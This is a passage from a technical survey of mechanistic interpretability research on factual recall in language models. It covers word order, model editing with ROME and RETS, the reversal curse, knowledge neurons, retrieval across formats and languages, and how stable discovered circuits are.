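The table shows what the vector at each position can reflect, given that attention reads only the current and earlier tokens.

| Position | "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" | "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" |
|---|---|---|
| "mother tongue" | relation only | subject and relation |
| "Merkel" | subject and relation | subject only |
| "is" | subject and relation | subject and relation |

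In the relation-first prompt, the vectors at "The mother tongue of" are the same for every subject. At "Merkel", the model has the full name and the full relation, so the early MLPs there could look up "German" directly, without adding Merkel's party or birthplace. The final word comes immediately after the name, so information about Merkel at that position has to come from the name's tokens.

In the subject-first prompt, the vector at "Merkel" can't reflect the question, which comes later. At "mother", attention can copy information from the name, but the question could still be about Merkel's mother. The question is complete at "tongue". The model could retrieve "German" there and pass it on to "is", or it could extract "German" directly from the vector at "Merkel" when it processes "is".

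Causal attention permits these routes, but the model doesn't have to use them. Even when the relation comes first, the model could add the same attributes at "Merkel" as it does when the subject comes first, then select one later.

### Blocking attention in each order

Geva and colleagues split their attention knockout results by the position of the subject. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject had its effect in the same range of layers whether the subject or the relation came first, so extraction seems to happen at a similar depth in either order. Blocking attention to the relation's words had a larger effect, spread over more layers, when those words came before the subject.

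Leakage would have the opposite effect. When the relation comes first, the name's vectors can carry it too, so the final position can still get the relation from them when researchers block the relation's own tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the damage done by blocking the first token, which belongs to the relation in relation-first prompts. They measured that damage across the whole sample but not separately for each order, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain without the damage.

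Their grouping is also rough, because it depends on whether the subject opens the prompt. It would count "In Nykarleby, the language spoken is" as relation-first, although almost all of the relation comes after the subject.

### When the subject comes first

Yu and colleagues based their four-stage account on 889 subject-first queries to Llama-2-7B, such as "Mozart's mother is". For questions about people, they measured how strongly the vectors at each position favoured the right answer (here Maria) over a conflicting one (such as Leopold, Mozart's father). As expected, the vectors at the name did not distinguish between the two. The vectors at the relation's words and the final position favoured the right answer only after attention had extracted attributes from the name.

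According to Yu and colleagues, the model retrieves Mozart's general attributes in layers 7 to 20, then combines them with the relation in layers 20 to 31, where both attention and MLPs contribute to the answer. They did not run the same analysis on relation-first prompts, so we can't tell from their study how much of this pattern depends on word order.

Subject-first order causes a problem when a question has two steps. The vector at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is", so in the upper layers it already favours "Maria" before the model reads "spouse". Yu and colleagues compared three candidates for 568 such questions: the correct person, the intermediate person (here Maria) and the person found by applying the second relation directly to the first person (here Mozart's own spouse). The correct person ranked highest in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate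 person in 42.4%. When the intermediate person ranked highest, the final position had drawn more heavily on the word for the first relation (here "mother").

Yu and colleagues describe the model as less accurate with this word order than with "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is". In that version, the model has read both relations before it reaches the name.

### When the relation comes first

The prompts that begin with a year are the best evidence that a name's vector can absorb information from earlier in a question. Niwa and colleagues found that the name's tokens attend to the year in early layers and the final position attends to it in later ones. Blocking the relation's words from attending to the year had little effect. The relation still follows the name in these prompts, so they don't test whether the name's vector absorbs the relation. Guo and colleagues found that it does in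 LLaDA, but LLaDA is a diffusion model, so the name's tokens can attend to the relation whether it comes before or after them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's, then restored clean outputs at one position at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of the answer's probability this recovered, averaged over layers.

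| Position restored | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation's words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that only the last relation token matters for processing the relation. But this token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The earlier relation words can matter despite their tiny effects, because restoring one of them leaves the others corrupted. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", the earlier words contain the whole question, but a clean "mother" next to a corrupted "tongue" may not be enough to recover it.

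The low figure for the last subject token is just as hard to interpret. In a subject-first prompt, noise in later words can't change the vector at that token, so restoring it can't have any effect. An average that includes such prompts will understate the effect of restoring it when the relation comes first.

### Does relation information take effect before subject information?

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when the subject and the relation each start to control the answer. The study covers four models and eight types of prompt, including capitals, official languages, past tenses, plurals, opposites and chemical symbols. Most of these are about words rather than facts about the world.

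Agarwal copied the vector at the final position from one prompt into another, at every second layer. To test the relation, he copied it from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and checked whether the answer changed from "Paris" to "French". To test the subject, he copied it from "The capital of Japan is" and checked for "Tokyo". He counted each kind of information as taking effect at the first layer where the copy succeeded more than 40% of the time, if it also did so at the next layer tested.

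| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect | Gap as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 | 31% |

The order is more certain than the size of the gap. The relation came first in every model at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%, but at 50% the gap shrank to between 14% and 28% of the network's depth.

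Information about the subject is already present in the early layers. When Agarwal copied the vector at the subject instead of the one at the final position, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. In late layers this fell to between 2% and 4%, while copying the final position's vector changed the answer in 88% to 97% of cases. The needed information apparently moves from the subject to the final position only at a late stage.

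All eight templates put the relation first, so the study doesn't compare word orders. Word order alone doesn't explain the gap, because the final position can attend to both the relation and the subject from the first layer. Geva and colleagues also found that relation information reached the final position first in both of their groups. Relation information therefore probably arrives first in subject-first prompts too, but the gap could be larger or smaller.

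One of Agarwal's controls shows that reading the relation first doesn't limit the subject's vector to information about that relation. He copied the final position's vector from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". At the best layer for each model, the answer matched the donor's relation and the receiver's subject, here "French", in 79% to 86% of cases. It matched the donor's own answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%. The information that produced "French" must have come from the tokens of "France", which the model had processed after reading "The capital of". The model may have made the capital more prominent there, but it still kept enough information to answer another question.

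### A direct comparison of the two orders

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort their CounterFact prompts by whether the subject or the relation came first. Most put the relation first. They then compared the paths their search found for each order, looking at how many layers the subject's name had to pass through and where the path ended. They found no strong trend, although paths for subject-first prompts apparently ended at later layers in Llama, but not in Qwen.

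This is weak evidence against an effect of order. Hochman and colleagues say the sample may have been too small, and their method examines only the layers that process the name. A model could need the same number of layers at "Merkel" in both prompts but add different attributes there. It could also do the final lookup at "tongue" in one prompt and at "is" in the other. Neither difference would change the length of the path.

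Other comparisons between studies can't isolate the effect of word order, because the studies also differ in other ways. Chughtai and colleagues put the subject first, in prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and found attention heads that retrieve the same attributes whatever the question. Agarwal put the relation first and used newer models. A fair test would ask each model for the same facts in both orders, leave the first token of the prompt unblocked, and measure which attributes are prominent at the subject's name. On present evidence, word order limits where the model can combine the subject and relation, but the model seems to follow a similar sequence of steps in both orders.

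### Editing a fact where the relation is available

Word order also affects how precisely an edit at the subject can target one fact. ROME changes an MLP's output at the last subject token. If the relation comes after the subject, the MLP receives the same input at that token whatever the question, so an edit to one fact can affect others about the same subject. In an example from Liu and colleagues, ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the model then gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua.

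Their alternative, RETS, edits a later MLP using its input at the last relation token, where the model has read both the relation and the subject. Like ROME, it treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches this matrix for the fact to be changed, and $v_*$ is an output that produces the new answer. The new matrix $\tilde{W}$ must satisfy $\tilde{W}k_* = v_*$ while minimising

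$$\|\tilde{W}K - V\|^2 + \|\tilde{W}K_r - V_r\|^2$$

The first term protects a broad sample of existing keys $K$ and their values $V$. The second term protects keys $K_r$, which come from prompts about other subjects. Without the second term, the edit would tend to affect everyone the same question is asked about.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, with an added test of other facts about the edited subject.

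| Test | ROME | RETS | RETS without the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer after the edit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| New answer when reworded | 96.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Other subjects keep their answers | 76.0 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
| Other facts about the subject keep their answers | 41.1 | 78.5 | 86.9 |

RETS does far better than ROME on other facts about the same subject, but worse on rewordings and other subjects. The model's text also scored lower for fluency (577.4, against 622.6 with ROME). The gain fits the idea that an edit can be specific to a relation only at a position where the model has already processed that relation. However, RETS also changes a later layer and adds a constraint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. Testing ROME separately on subject-first and relation-first prompts would be more informative.

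### Asking for the subject

"Angela Merkel's mother tongue" and "the mother tongue of Angela Merkel" both lead from a subject to an attribute. A reversed query contains the attribute, and its answer is the subject. For the fact "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the reversed query is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task as going from $A\,R\,B$ to $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. The inverse must follow from the original fact, so swapping the two names isn't enough. For instance, Merkel's mother tongue is German, but "German is the mother tongue of" has millions of correct answers.

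In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts for each order, with 30 wordings of each fact, and then asked new questions in both directions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
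|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on facts with the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one when the order was reversed, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure is specific to facts learned in training.

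GPT-4 shows a similar gap on real facts. It named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but it named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they don't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Text about a celebrity's parents probably names the celebrity before the parent more often than the reverse.

### Why a lookup might work in only one direction

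The associative memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed shows how this could happen. Suppose an MLP stores the link from Tom Cruise to his mother as

$$W = u_{\text{Mary}}\, e_{\text{Tom}}^{\top}$$

where $e$ and $u$ are a name's input and output vectors, as before. The two input vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the two possible lookups give

$$W e_{\text{Tom}} = u_{\text{Mary}}, \qquad W e_{\text{Mary}} = (e_{\text{Tom}} \cdot e_{\text{Mary}})\, u_{\text{Mary}} \approx 0$$

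This entry can only output "Mary". To answer the reversed query, the model needs a second entry, $u_{\text{Tom}}\, e_{\text{Mary}}^{\top}$. The forward sentence doesn't train this second entry, because "Tom Cruise" comes before "Mary" in it, so the model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" after reading "Mary".

Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that training step doesn't reward adding information about A to its representation of B. They also note that ROME's edits don't carry over to the reverse direction, as one would expect if the model stores the two directions separately.

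Later experiments support the part of this explanation that concerns training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate word order from the meaning of inverse relations. It attributes the failure to word order, not to an inability to understand inverses. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

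Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which predictions a model must be trained to make in order to recall facts in reverse. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on texts that put a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. When a sentence puts A before B, hiding A but not B in the copy trains the model to predict A from B. Gemma's reverse accuracy on invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45.0%. BERT-Large, which uses context from both directions and is trained to fill in hidden words, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never hid A, both models scored 0%.

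Even then, the two directions appeared to remain separate. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the MLP activations from which the model predicts the missing name in a fact and in its reverse, and found that they were far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. This is consistent with the model storing two separate entries, but doesn't prove that it does. The model is about to output a different name in each case, so the activations would differ even if both lookups used some shared information. The researchers also note that they tested only for linear links.

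### Is the one-way lookup inevitable?

The matrix example shows that one stored link doesn't work backwards, but a network could learn to connect the two directions in another way. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a one-layer transformer can do this if its training data is modified. A pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data modified this way, succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. The reversal curse therefore seems to depend more on ordinary training than on a strict limit of the architecture.

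*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that the curse arises because models' representations of concepts are inconsistent and entangled with one another. For example, if a model represents Mary Lee Pfeiffer differently when reading her name and when predicting it, what it learns about one representation won't automatically apply to the other. The paper reports that models designed to address both problems can reverse facts with high accuracy. This explanation is compatible with the one-way lookup, since the matrix above also uses different vectors for a name as an input and as an output.

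Larger models trained on more varied text show a smaller gap. Calderon and colleagues tested reversal on facts from Wikipedia, counting a question as direct if its answer came second in the source text. When asked directly, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always recall it. But the models may instead have relied on the options, which include the missing subject. If a model is asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is an option, it can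 recall where Oasis first played and check whether the venue matches. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model first lists likely bands and then checks each one, so neither result requires a stored link from the club to the band.

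## Does rewording or reformatting a query change how the fact is retrieved?

Queries for the same fact can differ in more than word order. "The capital of France is", "What is the capital of France?", a list entry that reads "Capital of France:" and a translation into Japanese are all queries for the same fact. A model may answer one correctly and fail on another even if its retrieval mechanism is the same for both. It could have stored the fact once and be unable to retrieve it from the second wording. It could also answer both correctly using different components. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to control what the model learned or examine its internal states.

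### Facts learned in a single form

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, controlled how models learned facts by training them in two stages, mostly using Pythia-410M and invented facts. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy saw the same facts in five forms: as a statement, as "Capital of A: B.", as a question with its answer, as a short dialogue, and as the instruction "Name the capital of A: B." Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any difference in how they retrieve the new facts must come from the first stage.

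When the facts covered five relations, the statement-only model completed "The capital of X is" with an accuracy of 0.983, but the list form "- Capital of X:" with an accuracy of 0.002. The five-form model scored 0.999 and 0.970 on the same two prompts. Results were similar for currencies, populations and founders. For birth years, the statement-only model reached 0.344 on the list form, since it produces a year more readily after a colon.

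A separate run on capitals alone tested more wordings:

| Query | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
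| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

Neither model saw the list form in training, but it differs from one of the five training forms only by a dash. The two queries that share no pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved much less. First-stage training therefore seems to help with particular ways of ending a query more than with new wordings in general.

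The model learns these endings regardless of which facts are used to teach them. Average accuracy on the two forms that improved most was 0.681 after a first stage with wrong capitals and 0.944 after one with currencies, compared with 0.012 after statements alone. More training on the new statements didn't help. With four times as many updates, the statement-only model still scored 0.000 on the list form.

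The last few words of the query matter most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948, while putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before the query made little difference. Across sixteen wordings, average accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.97 as the number of final tokens shared with the training statement rose from one to four. The three wordings that put the country before the relation all scored below 0.04, so word order may matter too.

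### The vector just before the answer

To find where retrieval fails, Jang and colleagues examined the vector at the final position, which they call the context state. They ran the statement-only model on the list form and replaced this vector at layer 4 with the one from the statement form. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the statement form from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect, so retrieval fails at the final position.

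The replacement vector could even come from a query about another country (0.951) or about a currency (0.946), and the model still gave the capital of the country named in the list query. The replacement vector can't have contained that answer, so it must have allowed later layers to extract the answer from the rest of the prompt.

Part of the effect comes from the last token, since a swap at the lowest layer amounts to replacing the colon with "is". A vector from "The weather today is" also restored much of the accuracy at layer 4 (0.734), but almost none at layer 6 (0.018). To restore accuracy at layer 6, the vector has to come from a query that names an entity.

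Most of the difference between the two forms lies along one direction:

$$d = h(\text{The value of X is}) - h(\text{The value of X:})$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the final position, averaged over many countries. Adding a scaled copy of $d$ to the context state raised accuracy on the list form to 0.921, even though the prompts never mention capitals.

The same kind of shift works during learning. Jang and colleagues trained the statement-only model on the usual statements while moving its context state towards those of other forms, then tested it without any intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after ordinary training and 0.100 after random shifts. So the state at the final position while a model learns a fact affects which queries can retrieve it later.

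In these experiments, wording affects how well a model retrieves a fact it has already learned. It is less certain how often this happens with ordinary facts, because they usually appear in many forms in training data. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on each new fact about eleven times. Prior training also matters, since the statement-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list form.

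### Do paraphrases share knowledge neurons?

A different approach looks for the MLP neurons that contribute to a fact and checks whether they stay the same when the wording changes. Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" in 2022 for neurons that appear to store a fact. To find them, researchers raise one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and add up how strongly the probability $P$ of the right answer responds along the way:

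$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

In practice they use 20 steps instead of a continuous integral. Neurons whose score exceeds a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that query.

If these neurons store the fact itself, paraphrases should identify the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on 27,610 facts covering 36 relations, using several wordings of each fact. They measured the overlap with a consistency score:

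$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

They called a fact consistent if its score was above 0.1 and inconsistent if it was below. For example, two queries about Suleiman I's position as shah activated similar neurons, but two queries about Christoph Ahlhaus's position as mayor activated different ones. Three methods of finding the neurons agreed that 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B.

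The threshold is generous, so even facts counted as consistent share few neurons across wordings. With Dai and colleagues' method, their average score was between 0.16 and 0.21. It is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the measurement. A neuron just above the cut-off for one wording and just below it for another counts as a difference. All three methods are also variants of the same gradient calculation. Measuring how much the neurons vary after a trivial change to the prompt would provide a baseline and make the scores easier to interpret.

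An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives some independent support. They set the weights of one query's neurons to zero and measured how successfully this erased the answer. For consistent facts in Llama-3-8B, the success score was 0.28 on the original query and 0.30 on its paraphrases. For inconsistent facts, it was 0.34 on the original but only 0.04 on the paraphrases. The neurons for an inconsistent fact therefore matter mainly for the wording used to identify them, although the low scores on the original queries show that much of the mechanism lies elsewhere.

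Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, called query localization, in which neurons correspond to queries instead of facts and attention selects the neurons for each query. To test the role of attention, they reduced the attention paid to the positions that received the most. This lowered the activation of the query's own neurons and the probability of the answer, while the neurons for other wordings and randomly chosen neurons changed much less.

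This shows that the neurons depend on information from attention. It is weaker evidence that attention selects among stored copies of a fact, because any neuron that responds strongly to a prompt is likely to respond less when it loses its main input, whether it stores a fact, recognises a phrase or does something else.

Different facts can also share neurons, which casts further doubt on the idea that each neuron stores a fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last layer of GPT-2 small and found that eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust signals from attention and don't store facts. This evidence is limited, since the final layer of a small model may work differently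 from the earlier layers where other studies find enrichment.

### Statements, questions and multiple choice

Changing the format can also change the model's task. The model must produce "Paris" to complete a sentence, but in a multiple-choice question it must match "Paris" to a letter. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model draws on the same stored fact in every format. They tracked how OLMo-3-7B handled 230 facts over the course of its training, using six formats: sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging whether a statement is true.

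Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$. If all formats share one store, then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

where $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first checkpoint at which the fact is available in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first at which the model can handle format $t$. In other words, once the model knows the capital of France in one format and can answer multiple-choice questions, it should be able to choose Paris. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

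The test counts a model as able to handle a format if it retrieves as few as 25% of the facts in that format. Some failures may therefore occur because the model was still poor at multiple choice, not because it stored the fact separately.

The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, Elhelo and colleagues trained a search to find the attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs to recall one fact in one format. Removing these components had to impair recall of that fact in that format, but barely affect recall of the same fact in other formats or of other facts in the same format. Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject's name replaced by placeholders also had to restore the answer.

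The search succeeded across all models and datasets. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the chosen components cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, but on everything else by no more than 8%. These results held for wordings not used in the search. Removing a component that only handled open questions would have lowered accuracy for other countries too, so format alone can't explain the effect.

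However, the search favored components specific to one format, so it could miss components that all the formats share. If many components each add a little to the answer, a model could use both kinds. Elhelo and colleagues found more overlap for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than for formats in which the model produces the answer. Facts that the model learned to produce also usually became available in the other formats, while the reverse was less common.

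### When the prompt contradicts memory

Wording can also determine whether a model uses its stored fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They replaced the question with one of four sentence openings, including "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and measured how often each model preferred Warsaw to London.

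The abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points and the conclusion gives it as 95, but these figures come from different tests. In Pythia models, changing the wording shifted reliance on the prompt by at least 80 points, both with and without unrelated text between the statement and the question. The larger figure comes from the test of all 31 models, in which Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0.0% of cases with the question-and-answer form and 95.0% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The effect was much smaller in GPT-2 models, at 7 to 16 points.

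A model that never prefers Warsaw in one form and almost always prefers it in another must have stored the capital. The question-and-answer form may resemble a reading exercise in which the preceding sentence supplies the answer, while "Of course" suggests common knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording greatly changes which source determines the answer, but they didn't compare the models' internal states across wordings, so their results don't show whether the model retrieves the stored fact differently.

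### The same fact in other languages

Translation changes almost every token in a query. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied two autoregressive models, XGLM and EuroLLM, and mT5, which uses one network to process the input and another to generate the output. They copied the vector at the final position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language and varied what the two prompts shared.

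Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish one asks for the official language of France. In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, copying the vector from the English prompt into the Spanish one often made the model answer "París", the capital written in Spanish. The vector specified the relation but not yet the output language. In slightly later layers, copying it into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital often produced the English spelling "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín". By then the vector specified both the relation and the language, but the subject still came from the Spanish prompt.

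A vector from an English prompt can therefore work with a subject the model read in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject and relation in largely the same way across languages, but extract the answer in a way that is specific to the output language. In mT5, information about the relation and the language reaches the final position at about the same time.

The steps also differ somewhat from those in GPT-2 XL. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late MLPs extract the answer in most languages, often when no earlier attention layer has extracted it, but attention dominates in English. Causal tracing showed the usual early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English prompts, so these differences can't come from language alone.

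Fierro and colleagues studied only correct answers. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined where recall fails in Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered a non-English query correctly, the logit lens typically showed the English answer rising first and reaching the top at about layer 21. The answer in the query's language overtook it only in the last layers.

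The model got 78.7% of the answers wrong. In 21.7% of these errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle of the network, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never reached the top in either language, so most failures happened before the final conversion. However, the lens can miss information, so an absent English answer doesn't prove the model lacked the fact.

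Lu and colleagues tested both explanations by adding two vectors to the model. The first was the average difference between the model's internal vectors for translation prompts and for recall prompts. With this vector added at layer 21, the model successfully converted 67.74% of its correct English answers, up from 39.56%. The second was an average vector from prompts that included five worked examples. Adding it at layer 3 made the model more likely to find the English answer. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19.04 percentage points. Because the same vectors helped with ten relations and several languages, they are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts.

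The two studies describe the last steps differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model seems to find an English answer and then translate it, whereas in XGLM and EuroLLM the output language is already set when extraction begins. Differences in training data could explain the disagreement. Alternatively, Llama's middle layers may represent a concept with no particular language, which the lens displays as English because the English word is the closest match.

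Newer models still give different answers in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) finds this in versions of Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and Llama 4. *PolyFact* (2026) compares ways of training models to be more consistent, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages, and attributes the inconsistency more to unreliable access than to missing knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that letting a model switch languages while it works on an answer improves recall, which is consistent with some facts being easier to reach in one language than another.

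### Facts that a bare question doesn't retrieve

A model can fail to recall a fact it has encoded even when asked an ordinary question in English. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first. Larger models encode more facts but don't necessarily recall them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew.

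Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If reasoning worked mainly by producing better guesses, the two rates should have been closer. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning made answers to the same question more consistently correct. This counts against the explanation that reasoning merely makes answers more varied, giving the model more chances to be right. Some facts may still have been easier to infer because the model had also encoded related ones.

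Experiments by Elhelo and colleagues suggest that by writing out intermediate steps, a model may reach a fact through components that the original question wouldn't have used. When the researchers removed the components that a fact needed in one format, reasoning restored most of the lost performance. Removing the components for the same fact in other formats hurt performance more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly.

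Rewording alone had little effect in Calderon and colleagues' study. They compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural versions, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. Jang and colleagues' experiment showed a drop from 0.983 to 0.002, but it made a very different comparison. Calderon and colleagues used two ordinary phrasings and large models that, much like the five-form model, had already seen many kinds of question. Their tests also compared overall performance, so facts that became easier to retrieve could have offset others that became harder.

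## If two prompts yield different circuits, does the model use different mechanisms?

Elhelo and colleagues found that a model needs different heads and neurons to recall one fact in different formats, and Chen and colleagues found different neurons for different wordings. A serious objection to such findings is that circuit-finding methods are noisy and can return different components on each run, even for prompts of the same kind. If a model has several workable paths to one fact, as Llama and Qwen seem to, the search may keep one path for the first set of prompts and another for the second, even though the model processes both sets in the same way.

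### Overlap and transfer

Most circuit searches treat the model as a network in which each attention head or MLP is a node and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. ACDC, a common method, tests the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the model's output barely changes. When two edges are redundant, the search keeps only one, and a slight difference between two sets of prompts can determine which one it keeps.

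The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 40, they contain 160 different edges between them, and the index is 40/160 = 0.25. Interpreting that score requires a baseline, which researchers can get by drawing two fresh samples of the same kind of prompt and finding a circuit for each. If those circuits also share about 40 edges, the 0.25 is no evidence that the original prompts differ. If they share 90, for an index of 0.82, the kind of prompt does affect which edges the search selects. The index also depends on circuit size, so a 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

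Even if two circuits reliably differ in their edges, they could be equally good descriptions of one process. Transfer is a more direct test. Researchers run the circuit they found for condition A on prompts from condition B, with corrupted values on all edges outside the circuit, and measure how well it performs. If A's circuit performs as well on B's prompts as B's own circuit does, the differing edges probably don't reflect different mechanisms.

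### New words in the same template

Two papers from June 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the form of the prompt fixed and varied only how common the words were. Their main task was copying. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They tested five conditions, four with words from different frequency bands and one mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

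To measure transfer, they first took the core, the edges that the search selected in all five conditions. They then added other edges from one condition's circuit and compared the gains in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

A value near 1 means the added edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only where the search found them.

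| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.94 |
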